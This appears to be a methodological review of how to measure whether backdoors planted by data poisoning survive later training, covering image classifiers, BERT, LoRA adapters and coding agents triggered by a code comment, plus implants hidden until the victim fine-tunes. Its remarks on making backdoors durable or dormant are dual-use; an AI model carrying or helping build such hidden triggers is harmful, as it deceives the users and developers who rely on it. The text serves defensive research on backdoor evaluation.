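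- **How fast the data changed.** Larger changes between updates made the backdoor fade sooner.
- **How many images the attacker poisoned.** Survivability first rose with the poisoning rate, then fell, and eventually reached zero.

The decline at high poisoning rates agrees with the earlier finding that fine-tuning removes densely poisoned backdoors more easily than sparse ones.

The learning rate affected survivability more than the length of training did. Going from 5 to 20 epochs per update shortened survivability slightly in most cases. Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced it to zero in every case, but accuracy after 15 updates fell to 91% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and fell back to zero within each update avoided most of this loss, keeping accuracy at 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10. Survivability was still zero in most cases.

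Li, Bhagoji and colleagues define survivability so that a score of zero means only that the ASR was no higher than 50% after the first update. A backdoor that still worked on 45% of triggered images would score zero, yet they take that score to mean that a single update removes the backdoor.

The measure also ignores anything that happens after the ASR first drops below the threshold. Lachnit and Karame's 50%-lifespan, by contrast, runs until the last time the ASR exceeds 50%. Three invented backdoors show how far the two can differ:

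| ASR after updates 1 to 5 | Survivability | 50%-lifespan, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% | 5 | 5 |
| 49%, 49%, 49%, 49%, 49% | 0 | 0 |
| 90%, 40%, 85%, 85%, 30% | 1 | 4 |

The third backdoor was a serious threat after the third and fourth updates, but its survivability is 1. Both measures also cover only the updates in the experiment, so a backdoor that would have lasted for 100 updates scores 14 here, the same as one that would have failed at the fifteenth. A plot of the ASR after every update avoids all of these problems and lets readers apply their own threshold.

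### Whether enough clean training always removes a backdoor

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, clean fine-tuning must eventually remove a backdoor. They start from a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data and fine-tune it on clean data alone. With a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, the number of steps needed to bring the weights within a distance ε of the clean model's weights is at most

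$$T = \frac{\alpha\, G}{\varepsilon\,\big(\alpha\, c_b + (1-\alpha)\, c_c\big)}$$

Here α is the share of poisoned data, G is an upper limit on the steepness of the backdoor loss, and c_b and c_c are the curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two curvatures are equal, the upper bound on the number of steps is proportional to α, so doubling the share of poisoned data doubles the bound. Halving the remaining distance also doubles it.

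The theorem assumes that both losses are strongly convex, meaning each is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and no flat directions. The attack doesn't change the lowest point of the clean loss, so enough clean training brings the weights there wherever the attacker left them.

Deep networks don't meet this condition. Suppose a model has two weights, and its clean loss is (w₁ − 1)². Clean training moves w₁ to 1 but never changes w₂, because w₂ doesn't affect the clean loss. A backdoor stored in w₂ would remain however long the victim trained. A real network has millions of weights, and many settings of them fit the clean data about equally well, some with the backdoor and some without. Clean training may move the network from a setting with the backdoor to one without it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

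The experiments also differ from the theory. According to the theorem, more poison requires more cleaning, but survivability fell at high poisoning rates. The theorem also assumes that the clean data come from the original distribution, whereas the data in the experiments drifted. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that the extra epochs helped so little because the weights may have been stuck in a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest, which cannot happen when the loss is strongly convex.

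### Two stages of training in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested three sizes of coding agent after 3,000 supervised updates and again after the 150 steps of reinforcement learning that followed. The trigger was a comment in code that the agent reads during a task. The attacker had trained the models with the comment at random places in the record of the task. For testing, the researchers placed it either at random again or at the earliest possible place, before the agent had done much work.

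| Model (parameters) | Random position: after supervised training | Random position: after reinforcement learning | First position: after supervised training | First position: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

With the trigger at a random position, every model started at a 100% success rate. Nearly all of the loss came in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning then changed little, with the largest change being a rise from 6% to 12%, or six more successes in 100 tests. Attackers can raise survival well above these levels by preparing the backdoor for later training.

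For the 7-billion-parameter model, the position of the trigger changes the ASR tenfold. If the researchers had tested only the first position, the backdoor would have seemed almost gone, although it still worked on a fifth of inputs when the trigger appeared elsewhere. But the position effect isn't stable, and it was reversed in an earlier experiment that divided the data differently. After supervised training in that experiment, the same model had an ASR of 51% with the first position and 40% with random positions. Reinforcement learning then raised these to 70% and 44%.

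The final ASR for the first position was 2% in one experiment and 70% in the other, although both used the same model, trigger and training procedure. The earlier division of the data allowed some overlap between the attacker's set and the victim's, but they had only two complete task records in common, so exact duplicates probably don't explain the gap. The two sets may have shared more tasks, with each containing different attempts at them.

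This reinforcement learning stage was too gentle to show whether reinforcement learning in general leaves backdoors intact. Its learning rate peaked at 5e-7, compared with a constant 5e-5 for supervised training. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives 0.15 for the supervised stage and at most 0.000075 for reinforcement learning, at least 2,000 times less. This is only a rough guide to how far the weights moved, but a backdoor would probably survive almost any training that changed the model so little. Reinforcement learning on a much larger scale may give a different result.

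The supervised stage had not reached a natural end either. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 3,100 more updates on the same data, the ASR fell only from 20% to 17%. They then took a model from near the end of this run and continued training it on either the old data or task records it had not seen before. On the old data, the ASR stayed at 16% for another 800 updates. On the new records, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. A reader who saw only the results on the old data might well conclude that the remaining backdoor was permanent.

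A flat curve may therefore mean that the model has little left to learn from that data. The comparison doesn't prove that novelty made the difference, because the second run was longer and used records of failed attempts, whereas the original records were all of successful ones. The researchers also didn't establish whether the agent still performed its tasks well afterwards.

### Testing whether a low ASR is permanent

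When the ASR is close to the floor, the training may have removed the link between trigger and target or only suppressed it. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, a backdoor that had disappeared came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. The difference matters to anyone who plans to train the model further or give it to others who will.

The simplest test is to continue training on clean data and measure the ASR again. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) did this with a 45-class classifier of aerial photographs whose target class was "parking lot". They applied fine-pruning, then fine-tuned the model on clean images to repair the damage from pruning.

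| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| After the victim's fine-tuning | 92.9% | 87.1% |
| After pruning | 61.7% | 20.1% |
| After further clean fine-tuning | 92.4% | 47.6% |

The second row shows a three-quarters drop in ASR after pruning. Part of that drop probably came from general damage, since the model also lost a third of its accuracy. The clean training that restored the accuracy also restored much of the backdoor, so the second row alone would overstate what pruning removed. The ASR to report is the one measured after this repair, because any defender would retrain a classifier that was only 62% accurate.

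Another defense, MIMIC, trains a new model to imitate the backdoored one with guidance from a clean reference model. It reduced the ASR of the fine-tuned classifiers to 0.3% when the reference was truly clean, and to 2.9% when the reference was a pruned copy of the backdoored model. After more clean training, the averages were 6.7% and 25.1%, respectively. The 6.7% average is hard to distinguish from the floor, because its margin of error is 5.5 points and this version of the ASR counts real parking lots, which alone contribute about 2% if the classes are equally common. At 25.1%, the backdoor has clearly returned, but how strongly is uncertain because the margin of error is 17.5 points.

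A backdoor that doesn't return under clean training may still have left a trace. A more sensitive test looks for it by training the model on a few triggered examples. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied five defenses to CIFAR-10 classifiers backdoored with four attacks. Each defense brought the ASR below 6% for every attack. They then trained the cleaned models for five epochs on 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label, a procedure they call retuning.

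| Model before retuning | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images in the retuning set | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Cleaned by pruning (ANP) | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Cleaned by unlearning (BAU) | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Cleaned by fine-tuning (SAM) | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Cleaned by fine-tuning (FST) | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| Cleaned by reconstructing the trigger (BTI) | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
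| Never backdoored | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Trained on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages are ASRs after retuning. They range from 55% to 100% for the cleaned models, except the one in the last row, and don't exceed 8.1% for the model that never had a backdoor. For the last row, the researchers cleaned the backdoored model with the attacker's actual trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. That model's low ASRs show that retuning doesn't produce a high ASR in every model that once had a backdoor.

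The backdoor didn't always come back so strongly. In a larger network, ResNet-50, cleaned with BAU, the ASR returned to only 17.9% for BadNet and 23.7% for LC, but to 98.5% for Blended. A ResNet-50 that had never been backdoored had ASRs of about 4%. Testing one attack or one network is therefore not enough to judge whether a defense only suppresses backdoors.

### Why the control needs the same further training

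The retuning images pair the trigger with the target, so they can teach a backdoor to a model that never had one. If retuning raises a cleaned model's attack success rate from 3% to 90%, the increase may come from an old trace or from new learning. If the same images raise a never-backdoored model's rate from 2% to 88%, the images alone account for nearly all of the increase, and the test gives no evidence that the backdoor survived. If the never-backdoored model reaches only 5%, most of the 90% must come from something the cleaned model already had.

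Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images small for this reason. They report that using even ten BadNet images instead of five would have raised the clean model's ASR considerably. The right number depends on the trigger, and researchers have to find it by testing several numbers on the control. The earlier experiment by Sha and colleagues follows the same logic but measures speed. They found that a cleaned model relearned its backdoor faster than a clean model learned it.

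Neither the cleaned model's own earlier ASR nor a never-backdoored model that skips the retuning can replace this control, because a comparison with either would show a large increase whether or not the backdoor had left a trace.

Unlike the cleaned models, the control that Min and colleagues used had apparently not been through any of the defenses. Its clean accuracy before retuning was 95.1%, higher than that of any cleaned model. Pruning or heavy fine-tuning might make any network easier to train, even one that never had a backdoor. A stricter control would put a never-backdoored model through the same defense and then the same retuning. The gap in the table is so wide that this would probably not overturn the result, but it could matter when the ASR returns to only 18% or 24%.

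They had the same problem with another test, which searches for small changes to the image that reawaken the backdoor without any retraining. Their first version worked on the cleaned models but also fooled a model that had never been backdoored, evidently because it had found changes that mislead image classifiers in general. They had to add a penalty for such changes before the test could distinguish the two kinds of model.

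Another way to look for a trace needs the original backdoored model but no triggered training. Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model with those of the cleaned one:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{cleaned}}$$

The mixture is the cleaned model at t = 1 and the backdoored model at t = 0, so the backdoor has to reappear somewhere in between. With the usual defenses, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After cleaning with the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The backdoors that reappeared early in the mixture were also the ones that came back in retuning. This supports the idea that the usual defenses leave the model too close to the backdoored one, but it doesn't prove that distance is the cause.

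None of these tests directly measures the danger to a typical victim. Retuning requires someone to slip triggered images into the later training data, and an attacker who can do that may be able to implant a new backdoor anyway. A backdoor that returns during purely clean training is more worrying, because its return requires no further action from the attacker.

A negative result from a backdoor scanner is not evidence of removal either. Neural Cleanse and TABOR search for a small pattern that makes a model put nearly all images in one class. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues found that, on average, both tools flagged the backdoors from all three attacks at release. After a single clean update, Neural Cleanse missed all three and TABOR missed two. The scanners look for an ASR of about 99%, so they miss a backdoor that has partly faded. Lowering the requirement to 50% made Neural Cleanse flag clean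 models as well.

### Backdoors that are silent until fine-tuning

Suppression can also be the attacker's aim. The aerial-photograph classifiers that Jin and colleagues pruned came from implants in which the attacker had put in a backdoor and then trained the model not to show it. The victim's own clean fine-tuning brings it out:

| Stage | Clean accuracy on aerial photographs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
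| After the attacker puts the backdoor in | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| At release, after the attacker hides it | 2.1% | 0.01% |
| After the victim's clean fine-tuning | 92.9% | 87.1% |

At release, the model classifies the photographs no better than random guessing among 45 classes. The victim wouldn't find this suspicious, because the attacker offers the model as a general image network that still has to learn the victim's task.

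Dividing the ASR after fine-tuning by the ASR at release gives 87.05/0.01, or about 8,700. The figure is meaningless, because the ASR at release has a margin of error of 0.01 points and the true ratio could be anything from about 4,350 upwards. Subtracting the floor makes matters worse. With an assumed floor of 2%, retention would be

$$\frac{87.05 - 2}{0.01 - 2} \approx -43$$

which would mean that minus 4,300% of the backdoor had survived. For such implants, researchers can report the ASR after fine-tuning next to the floor. Somebody who built the implant can also compare it with the 99.5% from before the hiding step, but an outsider who downloads the model doesn't have that version.

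A low ASR at release can mean either that the backdoor is dormant or that the implant failed. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack of this kind, Latent Backdoor, on an image network called CLIP. Its ASR was about 2% both before and after fine-tuning. Only the measurement after fine-tuning distinguishes this failed implant from a dormant one.

Even a measurement taken after fine-tuning holds only for the task the victim fine-tuned on. Jin and colleagues prepared five backdoored models for classifying photographs of house numbers, with the digit 2 as the target. They fine-tuned each released model twice, once on house numbers and once, from the same starting point, on handwritten digits. They measured the trigger's effect by counting the images of other digits that the model labelled 2 only when the trigger was present.

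After fine-tuning on house numbers, the trigger changed the answer to 2 for 45.2% of images of other digits. After fine-tuning on handwriting, it did so for only 0.04%, although the models classified 99.4% of clean digits correctly. The usual ASR for handwriting was 10.4%, but this isn't evidence of a weak backdoor, because the models labelled 10.3% of the digits as 2 without any trigger. The house-number figure may not be typical, because those victims' data included the images that the attacker had used. Both groups of victims started from the same five released models, so someone who fine-tuned one of them on handwriting and tested it would have found no backdoor, even though fine-tuning the same file on house numbers would have activated one.

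## Random seeds, datasets and sample sizes

Many published attack success rates (ASRs) come from a single training run, and repeating the run with another random seed can change them a lot. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. With only one run, a reader can't tell whether a backdoor's survival was typical or due to luck.

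### What each repetition tells

A researcher can repeat a survival experiment in five ways, which run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| What the researcher changes | What the spread of results shows |
|---|---|
| Test prompts | How precisely the test measures one finished model |
| Victim's seed | How much survival depends on the new classifier's starting weights and the order of the victim's data |
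| Victim's dataset | Whether the result holds for other tasks |
| Attacker's seed | Whether the attacker would get an equally durable implant by training again |
| Trigger and target | Whether the result holds for other backdoors |

Many papers repeat only experiments that take little compute or whose results couldn't vary much. Kurita and colleagues poisoned SST-2 five times with different seeds and trigger positions. The ASR was 100% every time, and clean accuracy was 92.3%, with a standard deviation below 0.01%. They concluded that the position of the trigger hardly matters, which is fair for the default recipe. But the paper gives only single values for the harsher recipe, where the same attack had an ASR of 63.1%, so we can't tell how much the ASR would vary there.

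It is also unclear whether Kurita and colleagues' five runs were separate implants. The development set of SST-2 has 872 sentences, so each sentence accounts for 0.11 points of accuracy. A standard deviation below 0.01% therefore means that all five runs classified the same number of sentences correctly. When Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored BERT on the same task with five seeds, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Kurita and colleagues' runs therefore probably shared most of their training.

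*Thinking Wrong in Silence* repeats only the compute-heavy step, implant training, using three different seeds. All three implants had an ASR of 100% before fine-tuning. The nine fine-tuning recipes gave ASRs from 0% to 100%, but each was run only once.

The choice of trigger can also affect the ASR. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained low-rank adapters that make a small Qwen model classify prompts as malicious or harmless, with a backdoor that makes it label malicious ones harmless. With 25 poisoned examples, the average ASR across three seeds was 100% when the trigger was a reference to an internet standard, but 79.4% when it was a made-up authorization from an administrator.

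Lelle's first experiment used one seed. The ASR was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25, which looked like a sudden jump. Running three seeds at each number from 15 to 24 showed a more gradual rise, with a large spread between seeds. The average ASR was 78.9% with 21 poisoned examples and 68.9% with 22, and the standard deviations were 15.5 and 21.7 points. An extra poisoned example is unlikely to weaken a backdoor, so the dip is probably chance. Each seed set the choice of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so the spread doesn't show which of them mattered.

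### Reading a spread near 100%

NeuBA, an attack by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, shows why readers should check what a paper repeated. They fine-tuned one backdoored BERT with five victim seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. The table below gives their results for film reviews with one, two or five triggers each. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Triggers per review | ASR for "positive" | ASR for "negative" | Lowest of the five runs for "negative" |
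|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98 ± 0.04 | 93.05 ± 13.69 | about 66% |
| 2 | 99.98 ± 0.04 | 96.50 ± 7.00 | about 83% |
| 5 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 97.49 ± 5.02 | about 87% |

With one trigger, the two labels have very different spreads on the same task. The range 93.05 ± 13.69 extends from about 79% to 107%, but an ASR can't exceed 100%. With a mean this close to the limit and a standard deviation this large, most runs must be near 100% and a few much lower.

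With five runs, the mean and standard deviation nearly determine the individual results. On film reviews, the mean is 6.95 points short of 100, so the five runs together are 34.75 points short. The standard deviation is largest when one run accounts for the whole shortfall, in which case it is twice the gap between the mean and 100, or 13.90. The reported 13.69 is almost that high, so four runs must have been close to 100% and one at about 66%. On the toxicity task, the ASR for "not toxic" was 91.92 ± 16.17, which fits four runs at 100% and one at about 60%. These estimates assume that the standard deviation was calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs. Dividing by one less, which is also common, would put the low run on film reviews at about 69%.

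The trigger usually gave the attacker complete control over the "negative" label, but in one run in five it failed a third of the time, so the mean of 93% describes neither case. Even that run's figure is favourable to the attack, because Zhang, Xiao and colleagues report the best of six triggers for each label. The label that a trigger produces changes from seed to seed, so perhaps only a weak trigger produced "negative" in that run.

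The mean attack success rate (ASR) can be far from the ASR of every run. If a backdoor survives completely in five runs and disappears in five, its mean ASR is 50%, the same as if it worked on half of the triggered inputs in all ten. On a Llama model, Lelle's three backdoored adapters had ASRs of 30%, about 90% and about 97%. Their mean is 72%, 18 points from the nearest result.

Showing every run, as a list or as points on a plot, is better than reporting a mean and standard deviation, and with five or ten runs it takes no more space. Researchers can also report the share of runs in which the ASR exceeds a threshold, such as 50%, as long as they choose the threshold in advance.

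A different random seed can also overturn a claim. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) repeated published tests of two safeguards designed to survive further training, using five seeds for each setting. The published values were within the range of the new ones, but the worst runs contradicted the claim of durability. The results also changed with different training code, a slightly different learning-rate schedule or another test prompt format. The study tested safeguards rather than backdoors, but a backdoor survival study with only one run has the same problem, because its result may be unusual even if it is reported correctly.

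### How precisely a test measures one model

Even if the model stays the same, a test on a different set of prompts would give a slightly different ASR. A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. For a share $\hat p$ of successes among n prompts, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

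where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The usual textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes, as if 100 failures proved that the attack never works. The Wilson formula doesn't have this flaw.

Three results that occur among Zhan and colleagues' coding agents have these intervals:

| Successes among 100 prompts | 95% interval for the ASR |
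|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| 7 | 3.4% to 13.7% |
| 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% |

The intervals for 7 and 8 overlap almost entirely, so a change from one to the other is no evidence that training strengthened or weakened the backdoor. Zero successes are compatible with an ASR of up to 3.7%, which could still matter for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day. To lower this limit to 1%, a researcher would need about 380 prompts with no successes.

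### Using the same prompts before and after

Some prompts are easier to attack than others. If a researcher tests the model on one set of prompts before fine-tuning and on a different set afterwards, part of the change in ASR may come from the prompts. Using the same prompts both times avoids this and allows a paired test, which compares the two results for each prompt.

McNemar's test is the standard choice for results that are either success or failure. It compares the number of prompts whose result changed from failure to success with the number that changed from success to failure, and ignores the rest. If training had no effect on the backdoor, the two numbers should be about equal.

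In one test of Zhan and colleagues' largest agent, reinforcement learning raised the number of successes from 6 to 12 on the same 100 prompts. If the six original successes remained and six new ones appeared, all six changes went in the same direction, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, by chance. But the agent might also have stopped attacking on all six original prompts and started on twelve others. A split of 12 to 6, or a more uneven one, happens by chance about 24% of the time. The paper gives only the totals, and readers would need the result for every prompt to tell which case is closer to the truth.

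### Why more prompts don't replace more implants

A paired test on thousands of prompts can show that one model changed, but a backdoor implanted by another attacker might change differently under the same fine-tuning. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish conclusions about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. To allow conclusions about the procedure for BERT, they trained 25 versions that differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training data.

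The same distinction applies to implants. Suppose a researcher trains m implants, fine-tunes each of them v times and tests every resulting model on n new prompts. The variance of the average ASR is then approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_I^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{mv} + \frac{p(1-p)}{mvn}$$

where σ_I is the standard deviation between implants, σ_V is the standard deviation between victims who start from the same implant, and p is the ASR. Adding prompts shrinks only the last term. If σ_I is 15 points, σ_V is 10 points and the ASR is about 50%, the standard error of the average, which is the square root of this variance, is:

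| Implants | Victim runs per implant | Prompts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 18.7 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 18.0 points |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 15.8 points |
| 5 | 1 | 100 | 8.4 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts makes almost no difference. Five fine-tuning runs help much more when each starts from a different implant. The two standard deviations are invented, but Lelle's spread of up to 21.7 points between seeds suggests they are not extreme.

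In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, the ASR was 33% after one recipe and 69% after another that differed only in weight decay. With 100 test inputs each, the confidence intervals are about 25% to 43% and 59% to 77%, so the choice of test inputs can't explain the gap, but the random seed could because each recipe was run only once.

Sellam and colleagues also describe the Multi-Bootstrap, a way to calculate the uncertainty from seeds and test items together. The researcher randomly samples the trained models and the test items, allowing repeats in both, then computes the average result. Repeating this many times shows how much the average would vary. When a study compares two treatments of the same models, each draw keeps the two versions of a model together, so differences between models largely cancel out. The method works well with 25 models, but with only three or five it tends to give intervals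 that are too narrow.

### Averaging over datasets

Papers often average the ASR over several datasets. The average is hard to interpret if the datasets have different floors. With Kurita and colleagues' default recipe, the floor is 7.3% on toxicity and 0.4% on spam. If both backdoors started at 100%, an ASR of 10% therefore means retention of about 3% on toxicity but nearly 10% on spam.

The number of classes causes a similar problem. If 55% of triggered inputs fall into one class, that is close to chance for a dataset with two equally common classes and far above chance for one with ten. Researchers should subtract the floor separately for each dataset before averaging. They should also say whether they averaged the datasets' percentages or pooled all the test inputs, because pooling gives the largest dataset the most weight.

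An average can also hide a reversal. In this invented example, two implants go through the same fine-tuning on three datasets:

| Dataset | ASR of implant A | ASR of implant B |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 70% |
| Toxic comments | 90% | 65% |
| Spam | 10% | 60% |
| Average | 65% | 65% |

A is clearly more durable than B on two datasets but almost gone on the third, so the averages make the two look equally durable. An attacker who wanted to get past a spam filter would choose B.

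*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* contains a real reversal. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, the attack had these ASRs in two types of image network:

| Dataset | Simple convolutional network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | over 99% | 40.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 71.1% | 3.1% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 4.9% | 21.9% |
| Average | about 58% | about 22% |

On average, the backdoor appears far more durable in the simple network, but on traffic signs it survived better in ResNet-18. A researcher who tested only one dataset could have reached either conclusion, depending on which dataset they used.

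A single dataset can also dominate the average. When the attacker had the victim's data, Kurita and colleagues' RIPPLe attack had ASRs of 100% on sentiment, 100% on toxicity and 0.4% on spam. The average is 67%, which is far from all three results. BadNet has the highest average of the three attacks, 99%, only because the average includes its useless spam filter.

### Choosing which result to report

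Researchers who measure the ASR many times can make a backdoor look stronger or weaker by choosing which measurement to publish. Suppose the true ASR stays at 20% for 20 epochs, and researchers test the model after each epoch on 100 new prompts. By chance alone, the highest of the 20 results will average about 28% and the lowest about 13%. Without falsifying any data, researchers could report the highest result when proposing an attack or the lowest when proposing a defense.

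Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the model without looking at the ASR. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues tested the version of each model that did best on clean development data, which is the one a victim would probably keep. Always using the final checkpoint also avoids selecting on the ASR, although a real victim might have stopped earlier. A plot of the ASR over the whole run shows whether the chosen checkpoint was typical.

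Reporting the best of several triggers can be reasonable if the attacker could make the same choice. An attacker who can query the finished model can try them all and keep the one that works best. The average over triggers better describes an attacker who has only one attempt. Researchers can report both, and should state how many triggers, seeds and checkpoints they tried.

### A design for a small budget

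A researcher who can afford about 20 fine-tuning runs and wants to compare two fine-tuning recipes could proceed as follows:

1. Train six implants with the same recipe but different seeds, and record the ASR of each one before fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune every implant with both of the victim's recipes. Give each implant its own victim seed and use that seed for both recipes.
3. Fine-tune a never-backdoored model with both recipes and three seeds, to measure the floor and how much it varies.
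4. Test every model on the same 200 prompts, with the trigger and without it.
5. Choose the trigger, the checkpoint and any threshold before measuring the ASR after fine-tuning, and publish every run.

This takes 18 fine-tuning runs. Six implants are the minimum for a simple test of direction at the usual 5% level. If the two recipes were equally effective, one of them would leave a lower ASR in all six implants about 3% of the time by chance. With three implants, complete agreement would happen by chance 25% of the time.

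If the difference in ASR varies between implants with a standard deviation of 15 points, a paired t-test on six implants has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 22 points and will usually miss one of 10. With the spreads assumed earlier, the 95% interval for the average ASR under one recipe extends about 19 points either way. Both figures are rough, because ASRs near 0% or 100% don't follow the normal distribution that the calculations assume. The design can distinguish a backdoor that mostly survives from one that mostly disappears, but not an ASR of 20% from one of 30%.

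These 18 runs cover one dataset, one trigger and one target. Fine-tuning two of the implants on a second dataset with both recipes adds four runs, which is enough to notice a large reversal but not a small one. If the model is so big that the researcher can train only one implant, the remaining compute is best used for runs with different victim seeds, and the conclusion then applies only to that implant.
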